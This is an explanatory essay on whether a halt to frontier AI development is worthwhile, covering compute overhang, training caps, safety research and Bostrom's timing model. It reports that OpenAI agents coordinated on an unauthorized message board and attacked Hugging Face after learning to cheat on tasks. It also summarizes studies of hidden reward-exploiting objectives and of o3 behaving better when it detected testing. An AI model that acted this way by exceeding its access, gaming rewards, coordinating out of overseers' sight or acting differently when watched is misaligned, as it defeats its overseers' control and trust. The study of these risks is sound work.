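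Carlsmith has substantial reservations, mostly about a halt between countries that distrust each other. Governments can find large data centers, but research into better methods is much harder to detect. A body that approved further development would need technical secrets that rival states would not want to share. Above all, he fears that an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere would itself be a dangerous concentration of power, particularly if one country enforced the halt through military superiority built on AI. Democracies might also give up a lead to authoritarian states. He writes that, as evidence comes in, these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of the halts actually available, even if misaligned AI still posed a serious risk.

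He also rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety work and campaign only for a ban. A few extra years are of little help if nobody uses them to learn how to make AI safe.

### Is stopping too little worse than stopping too much?

Many of Carlsmith's worries are about too much restraint or the wrong kind. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people in the field worry about this far too much, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. Grace argues that badly designed rules would mostly slow development unintentionally, and that society could reverse a slowdown but not extinction.

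The comparison depends on a second claim in the same post, that a halt would probably not last for an extremely long time. If it did become permanent, the world would lose everything that safe superintelligence could have provided, and the stakes would no longer be so unequal. Grace compares the fear of a permanent halt to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Grace says the points were written very quickly and that this one may be missing something.

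The forum writer wolajacy (2026) disputes this claim in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI progress currently depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to restart. On this view, a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress, and never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But AI research recovered from two earlier winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, and chips would keep improving, as wolajacy grants. A delay of decades is therefore more plausible than a permanent stop. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts that the world could keep to such a decision.

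Temporary delay has downsides too. Amodei now wants a slower pace, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might have saved some of those who die during a delay.

Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and civilization's risk of destruction from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. He suggests that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by enough. The cut needed is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only people alive now, arrives at shorter delays.

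This calculation depends on how fast the danger is falling. In a hypothetical case where the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a year of research lowers it to 18%, waiting is clearly worth it. If the risk is instead 10% and a year of research lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points, waiting does more harm than good, although a 10% risk is still terrible. Carlsmith thinks waiting would easily be worth it in the early years of a slowdown, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. He is less sure about later decades.

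### How likely is the disaster?

*An International Agreement* calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, noting that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. It reports that many experts put the risk at around 10%. Amodei has said 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong", and Bengio has said 20%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Geoffrey Hinton has at different times said 10% within 20 years and more than 50%.

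These numbers are personal judgments that cannot be checked against any record of past superintelligences, and they often refer to different events over different periods. They show that many well-informed people do not consider the danger negligible, which is enough to justify precautions, but they cannot establish whether the right figure is 2% or 40%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the numbers. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and do not expect it to resemble a separate species with great autonomy. If they are right, people will still have chances to correct mistakes, and the argument from irreversible harm loses its basis. The case for a halt therefore depends more on the premise that AI could permanently escape human control than on any particular percentage.

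### What would end a halt?

An argument from irreversible harm can justify almost any ban, because nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe. One reader of *AI pause the case for ASAP* asked what would have happened if people had paused the internet until it was safe for children, or electricity until nobody could be electrocuted. The comparison is imperfect because electrocution has never threatened the whole species. But the objection still applies to any version of the argument that treats a tiny chance of extinction as enough reason to stop development. A halt can also have irreversible effects if it helps to entrench an authoritarian government.

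In a Scientific American article that treats the control problem as unsolvable, Tamlyn Hunt argued that only airtight safeguards would be enough, since a superintelligent system would exploit any gap. Hunt called for a pause during which the world would debate the matter, but on those premises no result of the debate could justify ending the pause. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is what counts as good enough. Carlsmith similarly criticizes advocates who would demand a formal proof of safety, or near-total agreement, before lifting a halt.

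The MIRI researchers do propose conditions for resuming development, which might include an alignment research field with a several-year record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. Sanders has been vaguer. When he argued for a global pause on Fox News, he did not say how long it should last or what would allow work to restart, according to The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (2026). The bill he announced days later ties the end of the pause to a regulator's rules.

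MIRI's conditions for ending a halt could be hard to meet, because during the halt researchers can build their record only on models that already exist. If AI changes as sharply beyond human level as Irving expects, success with weaker models may not persuade anyone about stronger ones, and the halt could prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to end it. Carlsmith's staged approach avoids this by letting developers advance in small, supervised steps, but each step carries some of the risk that the halt was meant to prevent.

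### Which premises could evidence settle?

Without stopping any work, companies could test how well anyone can predict dangerous abilities. Before each large training run, they would write down which dangerous tasks they expected the model to be able to do, and afterward publish how the forecast compared with the result. If the forecasts held up over several generations of models, governments could safely narrow the margin. Repeated surprises would strengthen the case for a low limit.

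Researchers can measure how fast alignment is improving, but only on the models they have. The history of other paused technologies offers some evidence about whether development resumes after a pause.

No safe experiment can show whether a superintelligent system would permanently escape control. If so, Irving is probably right that the answer would come too late to use, and governments will have to decide while experts still disagree about how likely this is.

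## What keeps advancing while large training runs are stopped?

The 2023 letter and the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would both stop large training runs, but AI also improves in other ways. During a halt, chip factories would stay open, researchers would keep finding cheaper ways to train models, and people would keep improving existing models. The claim that a halt leaves much of the risk in place depends largely on how far this other progress can go. Some critics add that this progress would build up during the halt and then arrive all at once.

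### What a cap on training does not cover

The research institute Epoch AI measures how fast the main inputs to AI progress are growing. Most of the figures below come from its *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November. The figure for growth in the total chip stock comes from its *AI chip production*, and the efficiency figure is one researcher's guess.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Would a cap on large runs stop it? |
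|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | Yes |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | No |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | No |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | No |
| Training efficiency | about 10×, very uncertain | Perhaps partly |

A cap on large training runs would leave most chip buyers in the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI and Anthropic, together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements. The five leaders could also use chips freed from training to serve more customers. According to Epoch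 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for the output of language models appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows only three- to fourfold.

Training efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to produce a given ability, is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how fast it improves, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their margins of error are included. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. Much of the gain may come from better training data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on how fast the price of running open models fell after removing the part that came from cheaper hardware.

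As MIRI's researchers noted, such gains erode a fixed cap. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is 50 times the Sanders-Casar threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could match Grok 4 while staying under the threshold about 3.6 years after its release (log 50 / log 3). At tenfold a year, that would take 1.7 years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only how quickly followers can reach a level that somebody else has already reached. At the rate in its title, matching Grok 4 under the threshold would take less than a year. All these rates come from a period when companies were free to train ever larger models, so they may be too high under a cap.

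Developers under a cap could also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Developers could keep distilling today's frontier models throughout a halt. Distillation does more to help weaker developers catch up than to raise the highest level of ability.

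Companies can also keep training a model after its main run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it did more of this later training on a smaller model. Later training also produced the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since the first one appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. A law could count later training toward the cap, but a developer who started well below the cap could still do more of it.

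A model can become more useful without further training. Engineers can give it tools for searching the web and running code, and divide a task among many copies of it. More and better chips let more copies work for longer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had already trained, so a cap on new training would not have prevented the break-in.

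Nobody can recall open-weight models once they are public. According to Epoch AI, the best of them trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026, so anyone with enough hardware would still have models close to the frontier during a halt.

A cap on large training runs largely leaves in place the risk of fraud, cyberattacks and other misuse of existing systems, and some of that risk would grow. The cap is aimed at models more capable than today's, and how well it works against those depends on how much time it gains.

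### How much delay does a halt produce?

Researchers combine hardware and efficiency in one measure, effective compute:

effective compute = hardware × efficiency

If a company has three times as much hardware and its methods are three times as efficient, it can train a model that would once have needed nine times the compute.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that hardware and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Governments then stop large runs for twelve months. Chip production continues and hardware still triples, but efficiency grows only 1.5 times, because researchers cannot test their ideas at full scale. When the halt ends, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times the starting level is within reach. Without a halt, companies would have reached that level after

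12 × log 4.5 / log 9 = 12 × 0.653 / 0.954 ≈ 8.2 months

So the twelve-month halt delays progress by only about 3.8 months. The delay depends heavily on what else slows down:

| Hardware growth during the halt | Efficiency growth during the halt | Level within reach afterward | Real delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | none |
| 3× | 1.5× | 4.5× | 3.8 months |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 7.6 months |
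| None | 1.5× | 1.5× | 9.8 months |

The last column understates the halt's effect, because a cap also limits capability while it lasts. In the 3.8-month case, the best new model a company could train just before the halt ended would benefit from the 1.5-fold gain in efficiency but not from the extra hardware. Without the halt, the company could have trained a model with nine times the starting effective compute, which is six times as much as under the halt. After the halt, companies would also need weeks or months to train the larger models.

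A longer halt causes a proportionally longer delay, but the overhang at the end grows exponentially. At the same growth rates, a three-year halt delays progress by about 11 months and puts roughly 91 times (4.5³) the starting level within reach.

A cap on the size of training runs may slow gains in efficiency, because some methods help more as runs get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. From small experiments and published results, they could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from a few methods whose benefit grows with scale. One is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

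If that holds for frontier models, a cap would considerably slow gains in measured efficiency. Companies would recover part of the loss as soon as large runs resumed, because the gain comes with scale, but they would still lack the results of experiments they had been unable to run. This evidence is thin, since the researchers extrapolated from runs of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs 100,000 times larger.

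### Would a sudden jump be more dangerous?

Belrose argued in 2023 that a jump in capabilities after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented. When progress is gradual, each new system is only slightly more capable than the last. Researchers can find and correct its faults, and use models they have already tested to help check the next one. After a jump, they would have less time to do this and might face a system far more capable than any they had studied.

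Belrose expected that pauses in practice would not restrict hardware research, since people use the same chips for games, science and much else. Chip performance per dollar had been doubling every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times higher after a decade. At the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would be more than 50 times higher, which strengthens the concern. Belrose thought that lifting the pause in stages would help, but that companies would still gain usable hardware faster than if nobody had paused, and that politicians might well abandon the schedule.

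The blogger Scott Alexander described the same worry in *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a debate over pausing AI. A six-month pause would barely slow progress on new methods and wouldn't slow progress on chips at all. When it ended, every company would rush to use the accumulated progress, so the pause would only replace gradual progress with sudden progress. Alexander was less hostile to pauses in general, and would consider one that governments used to set up a regulator or one timed carefully for safety research.

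How serious Belrose's concern is depends heavily on the size of the jump. In the one-year example, the jump equals about eight months of ordinary progress, which is uncomfortable, but people already see large differences between one generation of models and the next. After three years, it would equal about two years of ordinary progress, and the concern would be much more serious.

Some much larger estimates are hard to believe. One forum reader calculated that a three-year pause would let companies train a model with 32,000 times the effective compute. The calculation assumes a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after three years, but at Epoch AI's measured rate it would buy about 3.3 times as much.

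The argument also assumes that progress would be gradual if nobody paused. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this. Ability might rise sharply at some threshold even if compute grows smoothly. Once a company finishes training a model, it can also use the same chips to run many copies at once, so an overhang can exist without a pause. These are reasons to fear sudden change with or without a halt, but they do not show that a halt makes it less likely.

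### Would chips and research keep growing?

If investors expect governments to ban the next generation of models, they may spend less on the chips needed to train it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum essay drafted in August 2023, argues that companies would therefore not catch up quickly or fully after a pause. A pause would reduce spending on hardware, research and supporting systems, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the missed steps depend on earlier ones, so companies could not take them all at once when the pause ended. If a rebound took as long as ordinary progress would have, researchers would lose none of the time Belrose wants them to have.

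Readers of the essay replied that this works only for a very broad pause. One estimated that if governments capped only the largest runs, about 90% of the overhang problem would remain, because existing models are valuable enough to keep demand high. The evidence since then mostly supports the readers, at least over a year or two. Customers want more output from current models than companies can supply, and developers of frontier models are only some of the buyers. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest data centers take about two years to build, so builders would probably finish many of them during a short halt.

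Over a longer period the essay's argument is more plausible. Total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and according to Epoch AI it takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Some of that money is a bet on future models, which owners would be less willing to make if those models were illegal. In *Cruxes for overhang*, the research group AI Impacts asked whether a company that resumed large runs would continue at its old rate or catch up completely. Its answer was "somewhere in the middle", without an estimate of where.

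Governments could also limit chips and research directly. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research, and Sanders's data center bill would restrict the supply of computing power. Both would require more intrusive enforcement than a cap on large runs.

A later jump might also be safer than an earlier one, even if it were larger. If researchers used the 3.8 months gained, and the quiet months before them, to build better ways to monitor a model, the sudden arrival of a more capable model could do less harm than its gradual arrival a few months sooner. Overhang is therefore a drawback of a halt, to weigh against whatever people achieve during it.

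### What if AI systems do the research?

In the worked example, efficiency improves more slowly because human researchers lack large runs to learn from. AI systems now do much of the research on efficiency and could continue it during a halt.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed is also quite uncertain. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

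In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains what a doubling would imply. Effective compute grows through both hardware and better methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two and a half to three times as fast, for overall progress to double. Researchers need both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor's contribution must rise by roughly the square of the speedup in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about that speedup, Cotra estimates that the required rise is four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold by now because the easiest discoveries are gone.

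During a halt, AI systems would still supply research labor, and companies could move chips from large runs to smaller experiments. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of efficiency gains in the worked example, so that efficiency grows ninefold in a normal year instead of threefold, and total effective compute grows 27-fold. If the halt cuts efficiency growth to 1.5-fold while hardware still triples, the delay is 6.5 months. If AI systems can keep up the full pace without large runs, there is no delay. Automated research therefore makes the result of a halt harder to predict.

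Epoch AI's analysis gives some reason to expect a real slowdown, because if the most valuable new methods help only at large scale, AI researchers would need large runs to discover and use them. For that and other reasons, Ho leans against predicting a runaway acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent faster progress over the next year. The two findings are compatible because METR studied Anthropic while the company was increasing its compute spending about fourfold a year. Nobody has measured how well AI systems do research at a company that has stopped scaling up.

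A cap would also keep companies from using larger training runs to build AI systems that are better at AI research. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, interrupting that cycle early could gain more time than in the worked example, which holds the normal growth rate fixed. But once the cap was lifted, the cycle would restart with more hardware. A halt meant to prevent recursive self-improvement therefore has to limit automated research itself, as Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would.

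### Which kinds of halt does the overhang argument defeat?

The overhang argument is strongest against a halt that lasts for years, covers only large training runs, and ends on a fixed date with no limits afterward. Such a halt delays AI progress by much less time than it lasts, and leads to a large jump in capabilities when it ends.

On the figures in the worked example, a six-month pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter would delay companies by 1.9 months and leave about 2.1 times the starting level within their reach. That jump is too small to be especially dangerous, but the delay is also small. Alexander noted a common view that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large run anyway. If so, the pause might not have delayed them at all.

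Overhang is a weak objection to a halt that also slows chip production and research, and weaker still if developers can afterward increase the size of their runs only in steps. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang by how quickly leading companies could improve their systems if they wanted to and "were allowed to". If a regulator kept limits in place, the hardware would sit idle or be used for other things, and AI systems would not improve suddenly. The licensing that would follow the Sanders-Casar pause could work this way, if the new department were willing to refuse overly ambitious plans.

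A cap on operations can also fail without any overhang. A reader of the 2023 essay warned of "a false sense of security" if someone found a new design that needed far less training and was more dangerous than the largest language models. The essay's author replied that people could make this complaint about any useful precaution, and asked why it should count especially against this one. It applies specifically to a cap because a fixed cap becomes looser in effect as methods improve, and officials who don't lower it may believe they are still enforcing the original standard.

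An indefinite halt avoids the jump only while it lasts. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate Alexander described, expected such a halt either to collapse, releasing everything that had built up, or to need increasingly harsh international pressure to stay in place.

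## What would the extra time be used for?

A halt can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, including a jump in capabilities afterward, if people use the time to make the next models safer. If they make little progress on safety, they will face much the same danger later. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this point to Bernie Sanders, who had just called for an immediate pause.

### "Pause to do what?"

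Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, cited Patel's account of how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face organized themselves. Patel replied on X that pausing at that point would increase the risk of an AI takeover. Patel wrote that a pause might become important later, but asked "Pause to do what?" and said its supporters needed a clear reason for it.

Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) quotes the post and gives some of the reasoning, which is that a worldwide pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it. Patel would support a pause just before an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration that begins once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. People would use the time to make sure the systems were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors.

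This makes sense if governments can manage only one short pause. If they could extend or repeat it, stopping early would cost much less.

Under Sanders's bill, the pause would last until a new federal department had its staff and rules, so part of the time would be used to set up a regulator. Whether models would also become safer depends on what researchers could learn during the pause.

### What can researchers learn from today's models?

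Amodei asks the same question as Patel and thinks the answer has changed since 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can do all these things, so Amodei calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't. If slowing down delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, and researchers spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

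Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. Researchers would need at least some results before then.

Belrose opposed a pause in 2023 for a related reason. Alignment researchers learn by building a system, watching how it fails and correcting it. A pause would have restricted them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to test and relied on theory and toy experiments. Belrose thinks that work achieved very little and left behind misleading ideas, and expected a pause to bring back the same conditions. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten recounts, Daniel Filan objected that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, written in that period, got some things right and even described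 something like the direction of modern alignment research.

Amodei and Belrose agree that researchers need capable models to study. Belrose's argument was strong when the best model was GPT-4, but a halt today would leave researchers with models that fail in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week on an unauthorized message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report traced the breakout to its models' habit of cheating to complete tasks. Researchers can test whether changing how they reward such models stops the cheating without building a new frontier model.

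Controlled experiments show what this kind of work can achieve. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate it. Three teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its parameters or training data, did not. A regulator could apply that result now by requiring that outside auditors be allowed to inspect both.

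In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 model a written set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often recognized that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so the real improvement may be smaller.

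Neither experiment shows that the methods would work on a system far more capable than the people checking it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects better grading of models' work and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). The hope is that AI systems will solve the remaining problems. Carlsmith also expects automated alignment research to help a lot, and a halt would not prevent existing models from doing it.

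Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough even with this help, and thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. The two estimates partly concern different goals. A year or two is plausibly enough to correct known faults and make the next generation safer, but the evidence from current models does not show how long aligning a superintelligence would take.

### What would companies do with the freed chips?

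A company that stops a large training run can use the chips for safety research or to sell more of its existing service. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much this choice could matter. In the calculation, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and the safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model by the same proportion.

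The figures are illustrative and rest largely on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, the group for which Lifland writes. Gan assumes that a company normally spends 5% of its compute on safety research and that each month of this removes 8.3% of the later danger. Extra compute helps with diminishing returns:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the normal learning thus needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn by watching the models that customers use. Applied to a 12-month halt, Gan's formulas give these results:

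| Use of compute during the halt | Share for safety research | Reduction in later danger | Reduction if research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to customers | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 5% | 64% | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the compute freed from capability work | 55% | 89% | 67% |
| Everything goes to safety research | 100% | 94% | 76% |

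The largest gains come from moving the compute freed by a pause to safety research. Also taking the compute that customers use adds little. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to write safety protocols during the pause but reserved no computing power for safety research. A law could reserve some, but inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and much of the work serves both purposes.

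Gan's main concern is the difference between the last two columns. Suppose a government promises to keep the danger below a set level each month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research. Correcting that would take at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety. The schedule allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for the delay. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the correction would take more than 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

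If research is productive enough, both promises can be kept. Gan describes a company that spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its stock of chips has grown fourfold, so capability research needs only an eighth of them instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. At the lowest productivity at which the plan keeps both promises, about 69% of the assumed value, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value of the first 30 months of service, which is 13% of the value over five years, so no company is likely to choose this plan unless a government requires it.

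Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Amodei claims that better models have made it more productive. Gan accepts this claim as a reason for optimism, but says it is "not a number a regulator can rely on".

Companies would also have commercial uses for a slower period. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere but notes that extra time would be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. That is a reason for any agreement to specify how the time will be used, though it doesn't make the safety case wrong.

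### Simple, surgical and regulatory pauses

In the Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander sorts pause proposals partly by how they would use the time. A simple pause stops work for a fixed period, such as the six months proposed in the 2023 letter. Researchers might learn something useful in that time, but there is no particular reason to expect it. The organizers of the debate could not find anyone to defend this version, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander calls the letter a compromise that people signed to show support for one of the positions behind it.

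A surgical pause comes just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to study. It lasts almost as long as the leading developers' lead over less careful ones, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of slightly less than two years. A leading company could do this alone. Patel prefers this kind of pause.

A regulatory pause lasts until governments have prepared. David Manheim, another participant, suggested an agency like the U.S. Food and Drug Administration that would approve small or routine systems quickly and examine frontier models closely. It might test whether a model could hack computers or spread copies of itself. Alexander expects such a regulator to be overcautious, which is acceptable if the alternative is catastrophe but a serious drawback if the harms are modest. The regulator could still fail if a model deceived its examiners or did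 damage from inside the test environment.

Alexander notes that supporters of a surgical pause may not know when dangerous AI is close or how large their lead is. Gan's scenario shows how little time there might be to find out. In its 18 months of full-speed development, AI systems take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and 3 months to cover the second, and those last 3 months contain three-quarters of the danger. The monthly risk passes the government's limit after about 13 months, when AI has covered less than half the range and progress still looks fairly slow, so a company that waited for clear signs of rapid progress would stop too late.

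The scenario assumes that better AI greatly speeds up AI research. If it doesn't, progress will be smoother and the right moment to stop will be easier to recognize. A careful planner who doesn't know which is true would stop somewhat early and accept that researchers would have weaker models to study. Grace, who worries far more about stopping too late, would readily accept that tradeoff.

### How long would waiting be worthwhile?

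If advanced AI would save lives, some people it could have saved will die while we wait for a safer version. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a heart patient deciding when to have risky surgery. A more skillful surgeon may become available, but the disease may kill the patient first.

Bostrom looks for the launch date that maximizes the expected remaining years of life of people who are alive today. The basic calculation has four inputs:

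- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, set at 1/40, which gives people 40 more years on average.
- *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, roughly the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the share of the remaining AI risk that safety work removes each year.

With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the risk after *t* years of waiting is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and the expected remaining life is:

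E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay is:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

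If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105. The best delay is then about 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. With that delay, expected remaining life is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch and 40 if nobody ever builds superintelligence. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would die during the wait.

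The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

| AI risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
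| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A higher starting risk never shortens the best waiting time. The wait is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate speed. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that people do better to launch immediately, even at a risk of 50%. Patel's question is therefore about *g*, the speed of safety progress. If a halt doesn't advance safety research, *g* is zero, and an immediate launch is the better choice in Bostrom's calculation at every starting risk in the table.

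These numbers depend on a gain of 1,400 years of life. With a gain that large, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching, as long as the risk is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. In the 50% case, giving each later year 3% less weight than the one before lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years.

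In a more detailed version, safety progress speeds up once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent but have not yet fully deployed it. Researchers can then study the actual system and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall" and expects the fastest progress to last weeks or months, with further rapid progress for about a year. In this version, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. This supports a surgical pause over an immediate one, provided that developers can contain such a system while they study it, which OpenAI could not do with much weaker agents in July.

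Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. Including them could change the answer completely, because extinction would also prevent every later life, and Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Bostrom also assumes that a single decision-maker can set the launch date, with no rivals and no side effects. He lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. One that comes close to the "false sense of control" objection is that badly designed rules could produce "safety theater", with box-ticking that crowds out work on the actual risks.

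Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless treats it as a case for accelerating AI, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would quote it in favor of speed and ignore its limits. That seems likely, since Bostrom's summary of the advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

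### What should end a halt?

A fixed delay doesn't depend on what researchers find, so Bostrom also considers a plan in which developers test the system repeatedly and launch only when the results are good enough. Here, the probability that a system fails a test equals its risk of catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 80%, the system would have less than a 1% chance of passing three tests in a row, so the tests can identify a terrible system. At a risk of 20%, it would pass all three about half the time, so passing doesn't show that a system is safe.

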